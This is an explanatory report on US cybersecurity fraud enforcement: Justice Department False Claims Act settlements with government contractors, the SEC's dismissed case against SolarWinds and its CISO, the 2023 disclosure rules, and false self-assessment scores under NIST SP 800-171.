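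No whistleblower brought the Jelly Bean case, according to Fraud Fighters (2023), a law firm's website. The company and Jeremy Spinks, its manager, half-owner and only employee, together paid $293,771. Unlike Dell, Jelly Bean had no separate engineers and sales staff. Spinks had signed the contract and was the only person there to install the updates.

### Verizon

Both of these cases involved health information, as Arnold & Porter's *It’s Not Just About Personal Health Information* (2023) points out. The next case, in September 2023, instead involved a service that Verizon's business network subsidiary sold to federal agencies, meant to give them secure internet connections. Between 2017 and 2021 the service did not completely satisfy three of the security controls that the government required for such connections, according to the Department of Justice's *Cooperating Federal Contractor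 Resolves Liability for Alleged False Claims*. One control required encryption that had passed testing against a federal standard. Verizon itself reported the problem to the government in writing, and it paid $4,091,317.

### The settlements of 2024

In May 2024 Insight Global, a staffing company, paid $2.7 million over its work for Pennsylvania's health department during the Covid-19 pandemic. The state had hired it to supply contact tracers, who telephoned people exposed to the virus. State contracts usually fall outside the FCA, as Crowell & Moring's *No End “Insight” for DOJ’s Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* (2024) explains, but Pennsylvania had paid for this one with federal money.

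According to the Department of Justice, Insight Global understood that it had to keep the health information it collected secure. But its staff shared passwords, emailed personal details without encryption and kept those details in Google files that anyone with the link could potentially open. Employees complained to managers from November 2020 to January 2021, but the company did not begin to fix the problem until April. Terralyn Williams Seilkop, who had worked on the company's contact tracing, filed a qui tam suit and received $499,500.

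The largest settlement of the period followed in June and concerned a website where low-income New Yorkers applied for federal rent assistance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, ran the programme for the state, and its subcontractor Nan McKay supplied the website. Neither company completed the security tests that their contracts required before the launch. The site opened on 1 June 2021, and the state shut it down twelve hours later because some applicants' personal information had appeared on the internet.

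Guidehouse paid $7.6 million and Nan McKay $3.7 million. Both admitted that they had not finished the tests, and that testing might have prevented the leak, according to the Department of Justice's *Consulting Companies to Pay $11.3M for Failing to Comply with Cybersecurity Requirements*. Guidehouse also admitted that it had stored personal information in another company's cloud software without the state's permission. Such admissions are unusual in these settlements, although admitting to unfinished tests is not admitting fraud. The company that brought the suit, owned by a former Guidehouse employee, received $1,949,250.

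In October 2024 ASRC Federal Data Solutions settled False Claims Act allegations over screenshots that contained Medicare beneficiaries' personal information. A subcontractor had stored the screenshots on a server with an encrypted disk but had not encrypted the individual files. Disk encryption does not stop an intruder who logs in with a valid password. Someone broke into the server in October 2022 and allegedly obtained the screenshots. ASRC promptly told the Medicare agency about the breach. It paid $306,722 and gave up reimbursement for the clean-up, including at least $877,578 spent on notifying people and monitoring their credit, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Contractor Settles False Claims Act Liability*.

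A week later, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations about 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department or NASA. The university had told the Defense Department that it lacked some of the required security controls. The Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M* alleges that the university misstated when it would put them in place and did not follow up on its plans. The university also allegedly used a cloud provider that did not meet the Defense Department's standards.

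The allegation about dates implies that a promise about the future can also be a false security statement. A missed deadline does not by itself make a promise false, since the person who set the date may have meant to meet it. The department would have had to show that the university knew its dates were unrealistic or did not care whether they were. The relator, Matthew Decker, was well placed to know because he was a former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory. He received $250,000. Penn State denied that the settlement was an admission of wrongdoing and said it wanted to avoid "costly and distracting litigation", according to StateCollege.com's *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims It Failed to Comply*.

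### What Verizon gained by reporting itself

Since 2019 the Justice Department's internal manual has offered FCA defendants credit for disclosing violations, cooperating with investigators and fixing the problem. Crowell & Moring's *Civil Cyber-Fraud Settlement Highlights Potential for Cooperation Credit* (2023) estimates that this credit saved Verizon more than $1.3 million. Settlement agreements usually state how much of the payment is restitution, or repayment of the government's loss. Defendants often pay about twice that amount, but Verizon paid one and a half times.

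Restitution figures are available for four of the settlements. National Law Review's *Another False Claims Act Salvo* gives the figure for Jelly Bean, and Compliance Week's *Insight Global to pay $2.7M over lax security on contact tracing data* gives the figure for Insight Global.

| Company | Payment | Restitution | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelly Bean | $293,771 | $130,565 | 2.25 |
| Insight Global | $2,700,000 | $1,350,000 | 2.00 |
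| Comprehensive Health Services | $930,000 | $474,018 | 1.96 |
| Verizon | $4,091,317 | $2,727,545 | 1.50 |

Insight Global also cooperated with investigators and repaired its systems, but only after its own staff had complained, and it still paid double damages. This suggests that Verizon earned its discount by coming forward, though four cases are too few to be sure. Besides coming forward, Verizon named the individuals responsible, disciplined or replaced them, and helped the government calculate its losses. A court could not have awarded less than double damages.

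The discount is still a weak reason to confess if nobody else is likely to find out. Suppose a company would pay 1.5 times the government's loss if it came forward and twice the loss if it were caught. On those figures alone, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 75 percent. If the company expects to lose at trial and pay triple damages, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A company that finds a gap and keeps sending invoices also can no longer say that it didn't know, and its potential damages grow with every payment. And if an employee has already complained, as happened at Insight Global, the chance of discovery may be high.

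### Liability without a breach

The government did not allege any theft of data in its cases against Comprehensive Health Services, Verizon and Penn State. Its theory, as in the Aerojet case, was that the missing control was itself a loss. Breaches still matter because they expose failings that an agency might never have noticed, as at Jelly Bean, and make it harder for a contractor to argue that a missing control was trivial.

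The government did not base any of these settlements on a failure to report a breach, although Monaco had emphasised companies that hid breaches. ASRC, the contractor with the clearest duty to report a breach, had reported its own promptly. An unreported breach is also harder to find than a missing control, because fewer employees may know about it.

No court tested the department's theory in any of these cases. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises contractors, says the department usually investigates for a long time and then joins a whistleblower's suit only to settle it. In the Penn State case, the two sides asked the court for a long pause so that the department could finish investigating, and they settled two years after Decker sued, according to *DOJ Continues Crackdown on Cybersecurity Compliance with $1.25M FCA Settlement* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department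 did not file its own complaint in a whistleblower's cybersecurity case until August 2024, when it filed one against Georgia Tech's research corporation.

The sums in these cases were modest compared with the cost and risk of a trial, so even a contractor with a defence had reason to settle. Contractors that want to know which security failures are material therefore have to guess from settlements, which show only what earlier defendants were willing to pay.

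### Contract disputes as fraud

Contractors object that the Initiative lets the government turn an ordinary contract dispute into a fraud case, which the Supreme Court warned against in *Escobar*. If a security control is missing, the agency can already withhold payment, demand a fix or end the contract. Hogan Lovells points out that the Justice Department enforces security terms even where the agencies that wrote the contracts do not, and if an agency never enforced a term, its contractor may reasonably have thought the term mattered little.

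The objection is strongest when a requirement is technical or open to interpretation. ASRC's subcontractor had encrypted its server, and competent engineers might have disagreed about whether it had to encrypt each file as well. One of Verizon's missing controls required encryption that had passed a federal testing programme. Untested encryption may be just as strong, so an engineer could honestly regard the missing test as paperwork.

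The department answers that the scienter requirement protects honest contractors. Boynton acknowledged in 2021 that a company with robust security can still be breached, and said the department would pursue companies that knowingly ignored requirements or misrepresented their compliance. Brenna Jenny, a senior official in the Civil Division, also said in early 2026 that the department was not trying to punish the victims of breaches, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. Under *SuperValu*, an engineer who sincerely thought that disk encryption was enough would have a good defence.

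In several of the settlements, the department had evidence that the contractor knew. Employees had complained at Comprehensive Health Services and Insight Global, and Guidehouse and Nan McKay almost certainly knew they had not finished their tests. The Verizon case is less clear, because the department said Verizon disclosed the problem after learning of it. If Verizon had billed in good faith until then, those invoices were honest errors unless someone had been reckless. Verizon disciplined or replaced employees, so someone may have known earlier, but the department did not explain in its announcement what made the claims knowing.

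A judge or jury would have required that explanation. When a contractor settles before trial, only the Justice Department's lawyers decide whether its error was honest, and they are also negotiating the payment.

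## 2018 to 2026: the SEC, SolarWinds and what followed

In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, which began in 2023, a federal judge examined the company's public statements about its security and explained, passage by passage, which could support a fraud claim. The Justice Department's settlements lack this kind of explanation. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had defrauded investors, although the company had written its most important statement for customers.

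SolarWinds, a company in Austin, Texas, sells software that IT departments use to run their networks. It sold shares to the public in October 2018. Its main product at the time, Orion, monitored a customer's servers and other equipment from one place, so it often had broad access to the customer's network. Federal agencies and many of the largest American companies used Orion.

Customers tend to ask many security questions before they install software like this. SolarWinds answered many of them with a web page, the Security Statement, which it published in late 2017. According to the SEC, Timothy Brown approved the page. He had joined the company that year as vice president of security and architecture, and he later became chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of protecting a company's systems and data.

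### The Security Statement and the internal documents

In the Security Statement, SolarWinds assured customers that employees could access only the sensitive data their jobs required, a principle called least privilege. The SEC alleged that the company routinely granted administrator rights, which let many employees change systems they had no reason to touch. In a 2018 presentation, Brown wrote that the company's security left its critical assets in "a very vulnerable state". The next year he described access to critical systems and data as "inappropriate".

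A network engineer gave a more specific warning in 2018. Employees could log in to the company's network from their own devices, which SolarWinds did not manage or check. The engineer pointed out that an intruder with a stolen password could do the same, and then do more or less anything before the company noticed. The SEC alleged that the hackers behind the later attack got in this way in January 2019.

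SolarWinds also told customers that it enforced complex passwords. But a server from which customers downloaded software updates had the password "solarwinds123", which had been visible on a public website until an outside researcher told the company in November 2019. Nobody has shown that the attackers used it. The password mattered to the SEC's case because a company that enforced its own policy would have rejected it.

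The evidence was more ambiguous on two other subjects. One was SolarWinds' statement that it followed a defined method for developing secure software. In January 2018 an engineering manager acknowledged in an email that colleagues had told him the company did not do some of what the statement described, and that it needed to improve. The email could be an admission that the statement was false, or a complaint that some teams had not caught up with a method the company had already adopted.

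SolarWinds also claimed to follow the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary framework that is very different from NIST SP 800-171, the list against which defence contractors score themselves. It sorts security work into broad functions, such as detecting an attack and recovering from one, and has no passing mark because each organisation chooses its own targets. The SEC relied partly on a 2019 internal assessment, which found that SolarWinds had a programme in place for only 21 of 325 controls. But those controls came from a separate federal catalogue, and a company can follow the framework while failing many of them. Customers may well have expected more from the claim, but it is hard to prove that a company does not follow a framework that lets it set its own targets.

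### The attack

During 2020, Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update for Orion, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent the update to its customers, as many as 18,000 of whom installed it. The code, known as Sunburst, gave the hackers a hidden way into each of these customers' networks, but they used it against relatively few. The victims included dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices*.

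SolarWinds had two chances to discover the code earlier. In the spring of 2020 the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, noticed that its copy of Orion was contacting an unknown server. A cybersecurity company reported something similar that October. SolarWinds investigated both incidents but did not find the cause. When the cybersecurity company asked whether other customers had seen such activity, a SolarWinds employee said no and then wrote to a colleague, "well I just lied", according to the SEC.

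FireEye, a cybersecurity company, found the code in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. It told SolarWinds on 12 December. Two days later SolarWinds disclosed the attack in a Form 8-K, the report that public companies file with the SEC after an important event. SolarWinds' share price fell by about a quarter in two days.

SolarWinds announced in October 2022 and June 2023 that the SEC's staff had sent Wells notices to the company, its chief financial officer and Brown, according to JD Supra's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds*. The staff sends a Wells notice when it intends to recommend charges, so that the recipient can argue against them. The SEC did not charge the chief financial officer.

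### The SEC's claims

The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown on 30 October 2023 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. It alleged that they had defrauded investors from the sale of shares in October 2018 until at least 12 January 2021, according to the passage of the complaint that NYU reproduces in its database of SEC cases. The fraud claims, under Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a), concerned several kinds of statement:

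- the Security Statement
- press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds or Brown praised the company's security
- the risk factors in the registration statement and later filings, where a company must warn investors about what could go wrong
- the Form 8-K of 14 December 2020

The SEC also claimed, based on the same risk factors and Form 8-K, that SolarWinds had filed false reports. It accused the company of poor internal accounting controls, alleging that SolarWinds had not protected its software and data. It also accused the company of poor disclosure controls, the procedures for passing important information from staff to the executives who decide what to tell investors. The SEC alleged that Brown had helped the company commit these violations.

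The SEC had previously brought few cybersecurity cases. Most involved thefts of personal data, and the SEC usually accused companies of negligence or poor controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *A New Frontier for SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement?*. The SolarWinds case was the first in which it alleged intentional fraud over cybersecurity disclosures, and the first in which it treated weak cybersecurity as an accounting failure, as Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* notes. (The firm had filed a brief for former government officials who wanted the case dismissed.) The SEC asked the court for civil penalties, the return of any profits and an order barring Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

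In February 2024 the SEC filed an amended complaint with more facts about what SolarWinds and Brown knew. In SolarWinds' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the entire complaint.

### Judge Engelmayer's ruling

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024. Like Judge Hogan in the Dell case, he took the allegations as true and did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

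| Statement or conduct | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security Statement | Claim goes ahead | Specific assurances about access and passwords that internal documents contradicted |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | Puffery |
| Risk factors | Dismissed | SolarWinds had already warned investors about attacks of this kind |
| Form 8-K of 14 December 2020 | Dismissed | It gave investors a fair picture of a serious attack two days after SolarWinds learned of it |
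| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The statute concerns financial accounting |
| Disclosure controls | Dismissed | Two misjudged incidents did not show that the system was defective |

The surviving fraud claims were against both SolarWinds and Brown. Some accounts of the ruling mention only Brown, perhaps because charges against a security officer were unusual.

SolarWinds had argued that the Security Statement could not have deceived investors because it was meant for customers. Engelmayer rejected this because anyone could read the page, and an investor who wanted to know how the company protected itself might well look there. The statement was also plainly important to the business, since SolarWinds sold to organisations that cared a great deal about security and might stop buying if they learned that the company could not control access to its own systems.

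The SEC's case was strongest on the passage about access. The passage described SolarWinds' practices at the time in terms an engineer could check, and the SEC alleged that the company had done close to the opposite for years. Engelmayer thought that some of the alleged misstatements amounted to "flat falsehoods". He also found the SEC's allegations about passwords sufficient. Because investors would have read the Security Statement as a whole, he did not have to decide whether the passages on software development, network monitoring and the NIST framework could support a claim on their own.

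The SEC also had to show scienter, and Brown's position hurt the defendants on this point. He had approved and promoted the Security Statement, and had written or received many of the internal warnings. Unlike the relator in the Dell case, the SEC could name an employee who knew about the problem, and the court could attribute his knowledge to the company. Chief security officers will often be in this position, because they both hear about the weaknesses and review what the company publishes about them.

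### General praise and warnings about risk

Engelmayer treated most of the company's other public comments as puffery. For example, SolarWinds had written that it put a premium on the security of its products and backed them with sound processes, which gives a reader no definite information about who can access the company's data. He viewed Brown's similar remarks on podcasts and in blog posts the same way, despite the internal documents that had counted against the Security Statement.

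In its risk factors, SolarWinds had warned investors that hackers, including ones working for foreign states, might break into its systems, and that it might be unable to stop or even detect them. The SEC argued that any technology company could have written this, and that SolarWinds should have disclosed the specific weaknesses its own staff had found. Engelmayer ruled that the warnings were already stark and that the law did not require the company to spell out each weakness. He reasoned that doing so could have shown attackers which weaknesses to exploit, and could have misled investors into assuming that risks described in less detail were less serious.

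The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have updated its warnings after the two incidents in 2020, because they still described as hypothetical something that had already begun to happen. Engelmayer disagreed because SolarWinds had not worked out what caused the incidents. Orion had a great many customers, and receiving two reports of strange behaviour did not yet mean discovering an attack on all of them, even if the connection between the incidents looks obvious in hindsight.

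He was probably right about the two incidents. But he had read the risk factors as warnings about the future, and investors could read them alongside the Security Statement. They would then have seen a warning that applies to any software company and an assurance that this one had the usual protections in place, so the warning was adequate only if the assurance was true. This may not have mattered much in practice, because the SEC could still bring claims over the assurance itself.

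The claim over the Form 8-K failed for a similar reason. SolarWinds had written that the malicious code "could potentially allow" an attacker to compromise a customer's server. The SEC objected that the company already knew that attackers had used the code at three customers. But SolarWinds had also disclosed that the attack appeared to be the work of a foreign state and that as many as 18,000 customers might have installed the code. No reasonable investor would have thought the problem was minor, and the fall in the share price suggests that investors did not. Engelmayer was also reluctant to demand more detail from a company that had learned of the attack only two days before.

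### Are passwords accounting controls?

Congress passed the law on internal accounting controls in 1977, after many American companies had hidden bribes in their books. Among other things, it requires that employees have access to the company's assets only with management's permission. The SEC reasoned that source code was among SolarWinds' most valuable assets, and that weak access controls therefore broke the law even if the company told investors the truth about them.

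The SEC's reading of the law would have let it police cybersecurity at every public company in the United States. Judge Engelmayer noted that the same reading could let the SEC regulate the padlocks on storage sheds, or the safety measures at a water park whose owner counted customers' goodwill as an asset. He held that the law covers only controls that help a company keep accurate financial records, though other judges may disagree.

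A month earlier, R.R. Donnelley, a printing and marketing company, had paid about $2.1 million to settle SEC charges that rested partly on the same theory. The first judge to consider that theory in a cybersecurity case then rejected it, which is a reason to be careful about treating settlements as a guide to the law.

The disclosure controls claim was more conventional. SolarWinds had a system for rating incidents by severity and sending the serious ones to senior executives. The SEC alleged that staff had rated the two incidents of 2020 too low, so the executives did not hear about them in time to consider telling investors. Engelmayer wrote that a reasonable system can still produce mistakes. To win, the SEC would have needed evidence that the system's design was flawed or that errors were frequent.

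### How the case ended

In April 2025 the defendants asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find against them. They argued that SolarWinds had implemented the policies in the Security Statement, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025). The argument was plausible, because a company can have a real system for basing access on each employee's role and still give some employees too much. The internal complaints might then describe lapses in the system rather than its absence. In that case, the Security Statement would be misleading only if the lapses were so common that it gave readers a false idea of how the company usually worked.

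The SEC opposed the motion in June, arguing that a jury should decide whether to believe a defendant who explains away "his own incriminating words as 'hyperbole'", according to MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025). National Law Review reports that the SEC still appeared ready to try the case that month. In July, before Engelmayer had ruled on the motion, the two sides told him they had agreed in principle to settle.

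The settlement, when it came on 20 November 2025, was a complete withdrawal. In the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the parties agreed to end the case with prejudice, which means that the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the same conduct. Neither defendant paid anything or admitted anything. They gave up any right to recover their legal costs from the government and any claims against the SEC over the case. (The document contains two wrong dates: the SEC filed its complaint on 30 October 2023, not 20 October, and Engelmayer ruled in 2024, not 2025.)

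The SEC gave almost no explanation for dropping the case. It referred to Engelmayer's partial dismissal and said it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion". In its public notice, SEC (2025), it added that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The agency's leadership had changed since it filed the suit. The documents are consistent with either of two explanations: the new commissioners may have disliked the case from the start, or they may have feared losing on summary judgment.

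The dismissal left open whether the Security Statement was false, because Engelmayer never ruled on the evidence and the SEC did not concede that its allegations were wrong. Lawyers can still cite his 2024 ruling on web pages for customers, puffery and accounting controls, and other judges can follow its reasoning if they find it persuasive.

The dismissal also bound only the SEC and the two defendants, and investors can sue a company for misleading them about its security even if the SEC drops its case. SolarWinds investors had filed a class action against the company and Brown in a federal court in Texas in January 2021, within weeks of the attack becoming public. In March 2022, more than two years before Engelmayer's ruling, Judge Robert Pitman let most of that suit, which also relied on the Security Statement, go ahead. The investors had to prove more than the SEC did, including reliance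 and loss, but they had a stronger reason to continue because any recovery would go to them.

### The 2023 disclosure rules

The SEC can also use rules that require companies to tell investors about security. It adopted several in July 2023, three months before it sued SolarWinds. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public company had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, rather than of discovering it. The company could not delay that decision unreasonably. The Attorney General could allow more time if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

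Companies also had to describe each year how they identified and managed serious cyber risks, and how their boards and executives oversaw that work. This brings more security statements within reach of the fraud rules, because companies that might have said nothing about their processes must now describe them in a formal filing. Nobody can argue that statements in such a filing were meant only for customers. Companies do not have to list their controls or publish their weaknesses, so much of what they write can still be general.

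Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had criticised the rule on incidents, and in May 2025 the American Bankers Association and four other financial industry groups asked the SEC to repeal it, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). Companies have to report some attacks to the authorities in confidence, and the groups were mainly concerned that a public announcement four days later could undermine the government's efforts to contain the damage and warn other possible victims.

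This is a reasonable objection to the deadline, especially when an attacker is still inside the network, but a weaker objection to disclosure itself. Someone who bought SolarWinds shares just before the company announced the attack would have had good reason to want the news sooner. The national security exception covers some of the most dangerous cases, although it depends on the Attorney General acting within days. The SEC was still receiving comments on the petition in July 2025 (SEC, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, 2025).

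### A narrower role for the SEC

The SEC had already withdrawn other proposed cybersecurity rules in June 2025. These would have required investment companies and advisers to adopt written cybersecurity policies and report serious incidents to the SEC, according to CyberScoop's *SEC withdrawals cyber rules for investment companies, advisers*. The SEC dropped proposals on artificial intelligence and outsourcing at the same time. Together with the end of the SolarWinds case, these withdrawals suggest that the SEC did not want to supervise companies' cybersecurity.

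In February 2025 the SEC created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit and listed fraudulent cybersecurity disclosures by public companies among the unit's priorities. The word "fraudulent" suggests that the unit will look for companies that knew the truth rather than ones that were careless.

A company that relies on this policy when it publishes a security statement can still face charges if the SEC later becomes stricter. The SEC generally has five years to seek penalties, and up to ten to recover profits from intentional fraud. It sued SolarWinds almost six years after the company's Security Statement first appeared.

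### Would the case have made security staff less candid?

Many security officers saw the charges against Brown as a threat to their own work. They need to write frankly about weaknesses, because executives will not pay to fix problems they do not know about. But employees may stop writing these warnings if the SEC can later quote them as evidence of fraud. SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* describes a fear that teams would avoid thorough risk reports and that executives would publish only bland statements approved by lawyers.

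After the case ended, Brown's and SolarWinds' own lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), made the same objection. They accused the SEC of sifting through IT staff's everyday messages and treating discussions of risk as "admissions of fraud". The objection has some merit, because security teams look for faults all day and may exaggerate when they ask for money. A presentation with the words "very vulnerable" could come from almost any large company, including one with better security than its competitors. An outsider who reads a few dozen such messages, picked from years of correspondence, can easily get the wrong impression.

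The SEC answered that it had charged SolarWinds and Brown over what they told the public. When SEC (2023) announced the case, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, urged companies to "level with investors about known concerns". On this view, an internal warning creates no liability by itself and becomes evidence of fraud only when the company publishes something that contradicts it. The company can avoid that by correcting the public statement. The SEC thought a jury could judge exaggeration.

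The SEC's answer works well for the Security Statement. If Brown believed that access to critical systems was inappropriate, SolarWinds could easily have removed or rewritten the sentence about least privilege, and his presentations would then have shown only that he was doing his job. The answer works much less well for the claims that Engelmayer dismissed, in which the SEC tried to use internal warnings to show that the risk factors were too general and that weak security was itself a violation. A company could not have avoided those claims by correcting a web page. Security staff therefore had some reason to worry about writing down any serious weakness under the SEC's original complaint, but much less reason after the ruling.

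A company that responds by discouraging written warnings also creates new risks. Its executives may not learn about serious weaknesses until an attacker finds them. If it sells to the government, a policy of keeping bad news off the record could look like deliberate ignorance under the FCA. An employee who gives a warning may also need proof of it later. At Aerojet, Brian Markus's refusal to sign and his internal report helped show that he had tried to correct the company's claims.

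The objection is more persuasive when the SEC charges the security officer personally. A CISO seldom controls the budget or has the final say over what the company publishes, and the prospect of a lawsuit and a ban from corporate office may deter good candidates. Engelmayer's ruling does not remove that risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, CISOs, like other executives, can still face liability for specific, materially misleading statements they make about their company's security. A CISO who cannot get a false sentence removed can still refuse to approve it, preferably in writing.

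## 2025 and 2026: contractors' false self-assessment scores

While the SEC was withdrawing from cybersecurity enforcement in 2025, the Justice Department recovered more money from contractors than before. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, it recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements, according to National Law Review. The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative had brought in about $19 million in its first three years.

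Several of the new cases concerned a single number, the contractor's self-assessment score. Brian Markus, by contrast, had to argue about what Aerojet meant by "the majority of the clause's requirements" and about meetings that nobody had recorded. The Defense Department has since required contractors to score their own security, and an assessor can check the score by repeating the test.

### How a contractor scores itself

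A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement in NIST SP 800-171 that it has not met. It loses 5 if the gap could let an intruder seriously exploit the network or steal sensitive defence information, 3 if the effect on security would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect. Deductions can total 313 points, so the lowest possible score is -203.

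Contractors usually get no credit for a partly implemented control. The Air Force supplier that had multi-factor authentication on two thirds of its accounts, but not on some administrators' accounts, would lose all 5 points for that requirement. An honest contractor can therefore have a surprisingly low score, and a negative score does not mean that it has no security.

The contractor needs a system security plan before it can calculate a score. Steptoe's *Paper Trail Liability* (2026) explains that the plan describes the system's boundaries, how the contractor meets each requirement, and which other systems the contractor's system connects to. If there are gaps, the contractor also needs a plan of action that gives deadlines for closing them and names the people responsible.

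The contractor then enters its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a Defense Department database that officials check before awarding a contract. Since 30 November 2020, a company that must follow NIST SP 800-171 has needed a current score there to be eligible for an award.

That rule did not set a minimum score, which gives defendants an argument about materiality. If officials would have hired a company with a score of 40, they may not have cared that it falsely reported 110. The argument is reasonable for small errors but gets weaker as the error grows. A company that reports less than 110 must also give the date by which it expects to reach 110, so officials who see a false 110 don't know that the company has security gaps or that they should ask when it will close them.

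### Reported scores and assessed scores

In four of the recent cases, the government objected to a score a contractor had reported or to the lack of a valid one.

| Contractor | Score reported | Later finding or allegation |
|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE | 110 | -170 |
| MORSECORP | 104 | -142 |
| Georgia Tech | 98 | Allegedly based on a network that did not exist |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | None for Astrospace, and no valid one for Dover | -59 and 21 |

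LOGZONE, a contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. In February 2024 assessors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Defense Department's contracts, gave it -170, so it had lost 280 of the 313 points. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* alleges that controls were missing from May 2021, five months before LOGZONE reported its score. The date matters because a company's security can get worse in the more than two years that separate the two scores. The government also alleged that LOGZONE knew controls were missing when it certified its compliance, according to National Law Review. LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle the claims, which concerned two Navy contracts.

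The evidence of knowledge is stronger in the case of MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was -142. Until then it could perhaps have called the 104 a mistake, although a 246-point error would have been hard to explain. MORSECORP left the old score in the database for another 11 months and corrected it only after the government had served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts when it settled for $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, so this is one of the few cybersecurity settlements in which the main facts are not in dispute.

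MORSECORP would have been harder to accuse if it had never hired the consultant, but a company that files a score of 104 without checking its network still risks a finding of recklessness. A company that receives a consultant's report can protect itself by promptly correcting its score. It may lose a contract by doing so, which is presumably why some companies delay.

These cases do not show how common false scores are, because they include only contractors the government caught. Lawyers have more reason to pursue a gap of 280 points than one of 15, so a company that reports 110 and deserves 95 will probably never appear in a settlement. Other contractors may have filed equally false scores without any employee reporting them. To estimate how many scores are false, the Defense Department could assess a random sample of contractors and publish the results beside the scores they had filed.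 Its existing assessments could provide some of this information, but they would exaggerate the problem if the assessors mainly visited companies they already suspected.

### Georgia Tech's campus-wide score

In December 2020 Georgia Tech and the research corporation that signs its contracts reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system to score. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the score was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never hold the Defense Department's information.

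Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team had filed the suit in July 2022. It concerned the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defence research for the Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The government alleged that the lab had failed to install, update or run antivirus software until December 2021 and had no system security plan until at least February 2020.

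Georgia Tech denied the allegations. It generally argued that the contracts were for basic research and so exempt from some of the security rules, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025). It asked the court to dismiss the case, but the two sides settled before the judge ruled. The court therefore never decided whether the Defense Department's cybersecurity rules apply to fundamental research (Mintz, 2026).

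The research defence is stronger against the antivirus claim than against the claim about the score. If the lab held no information that the rules protected, it did not need the controls in NIST SP 800-171. But if Georgia Tech believed it was exempt, it could have said so instead of reporting a score for a system that did not exist. Georgia Tech might have replied that the score was immaterial because it was not required. The government would then have had to prove its allegation that the Defense Department would not have awarded the contracts without a score.

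Georgia Tech paid $875,000, or about 3 percent of the more than $30 million it had received under the two contracts. Penn State had paid $1.25 million the year before. The Georgia Tech case was the first whistleblower's cybersecurity case in which the government had filed its own complaint, and the government did not explain why it accepted so little. It may have worried about the research defence, or found it hard to calculate damages for missing antivirus software when the laboratory had delivered its research.

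### The settlements since the start of 2025

| Announced | Company | Payment | Work for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Health Net Federal Services and Centene | $11,253,400 | Military health insurance |
| March 2025 | MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Army and Air Force contracts |
| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Nearly 30 defence contracts and subcontracts |
| July 2025 | Hill ASC | At least $14.75 million | IT services for federal agencies |
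| July 2025 | Illumina | $9.8 million | Gene-sequencing machines |
| July 2025 | Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital | $1.75 million | An Air Force contract |
| September 2025 | Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Cyber-defence research |
| December 2025 | Swiss Automation | $421,234 | Metal parts for defence contractors |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE | $507,144 | Two Navy contracts |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | Quantum computing |
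| 3 November 2026 | ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Army, missile defence and NASA contracts |
| 13 November 2026 | Johnson Controls | $5 million | Heating, ventilation and other building equipment |

Whistleblowers brought at least eight of these twelve cases. Most of those whose jobs are known had worked in security or IT, but the one at Swiss Automation had been a quality-control manager. A government assessment revealed LOGZONE's false score, and Aero Turbine reported itself. The Justice Department did not mention a whistleblower when it announced the Health Net settlement.

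Health Net ran part of TRICARE, the health insurance programme for members of the armed forces and their families. Between 2015 and 2018 it sent the Defense Department annual reports certifying that it complied with security controls. The Department of Justice's *Health Net Federal Services, LLC and Centene Corporation Agree to Pay* alleges that it failed to scan its systems for known weaknesses and fix them on time, and that it ignored warnings from internal and outside auditors. The government did not need a score because an investigator could check whether Health Net had met its own deadlines for repairs.

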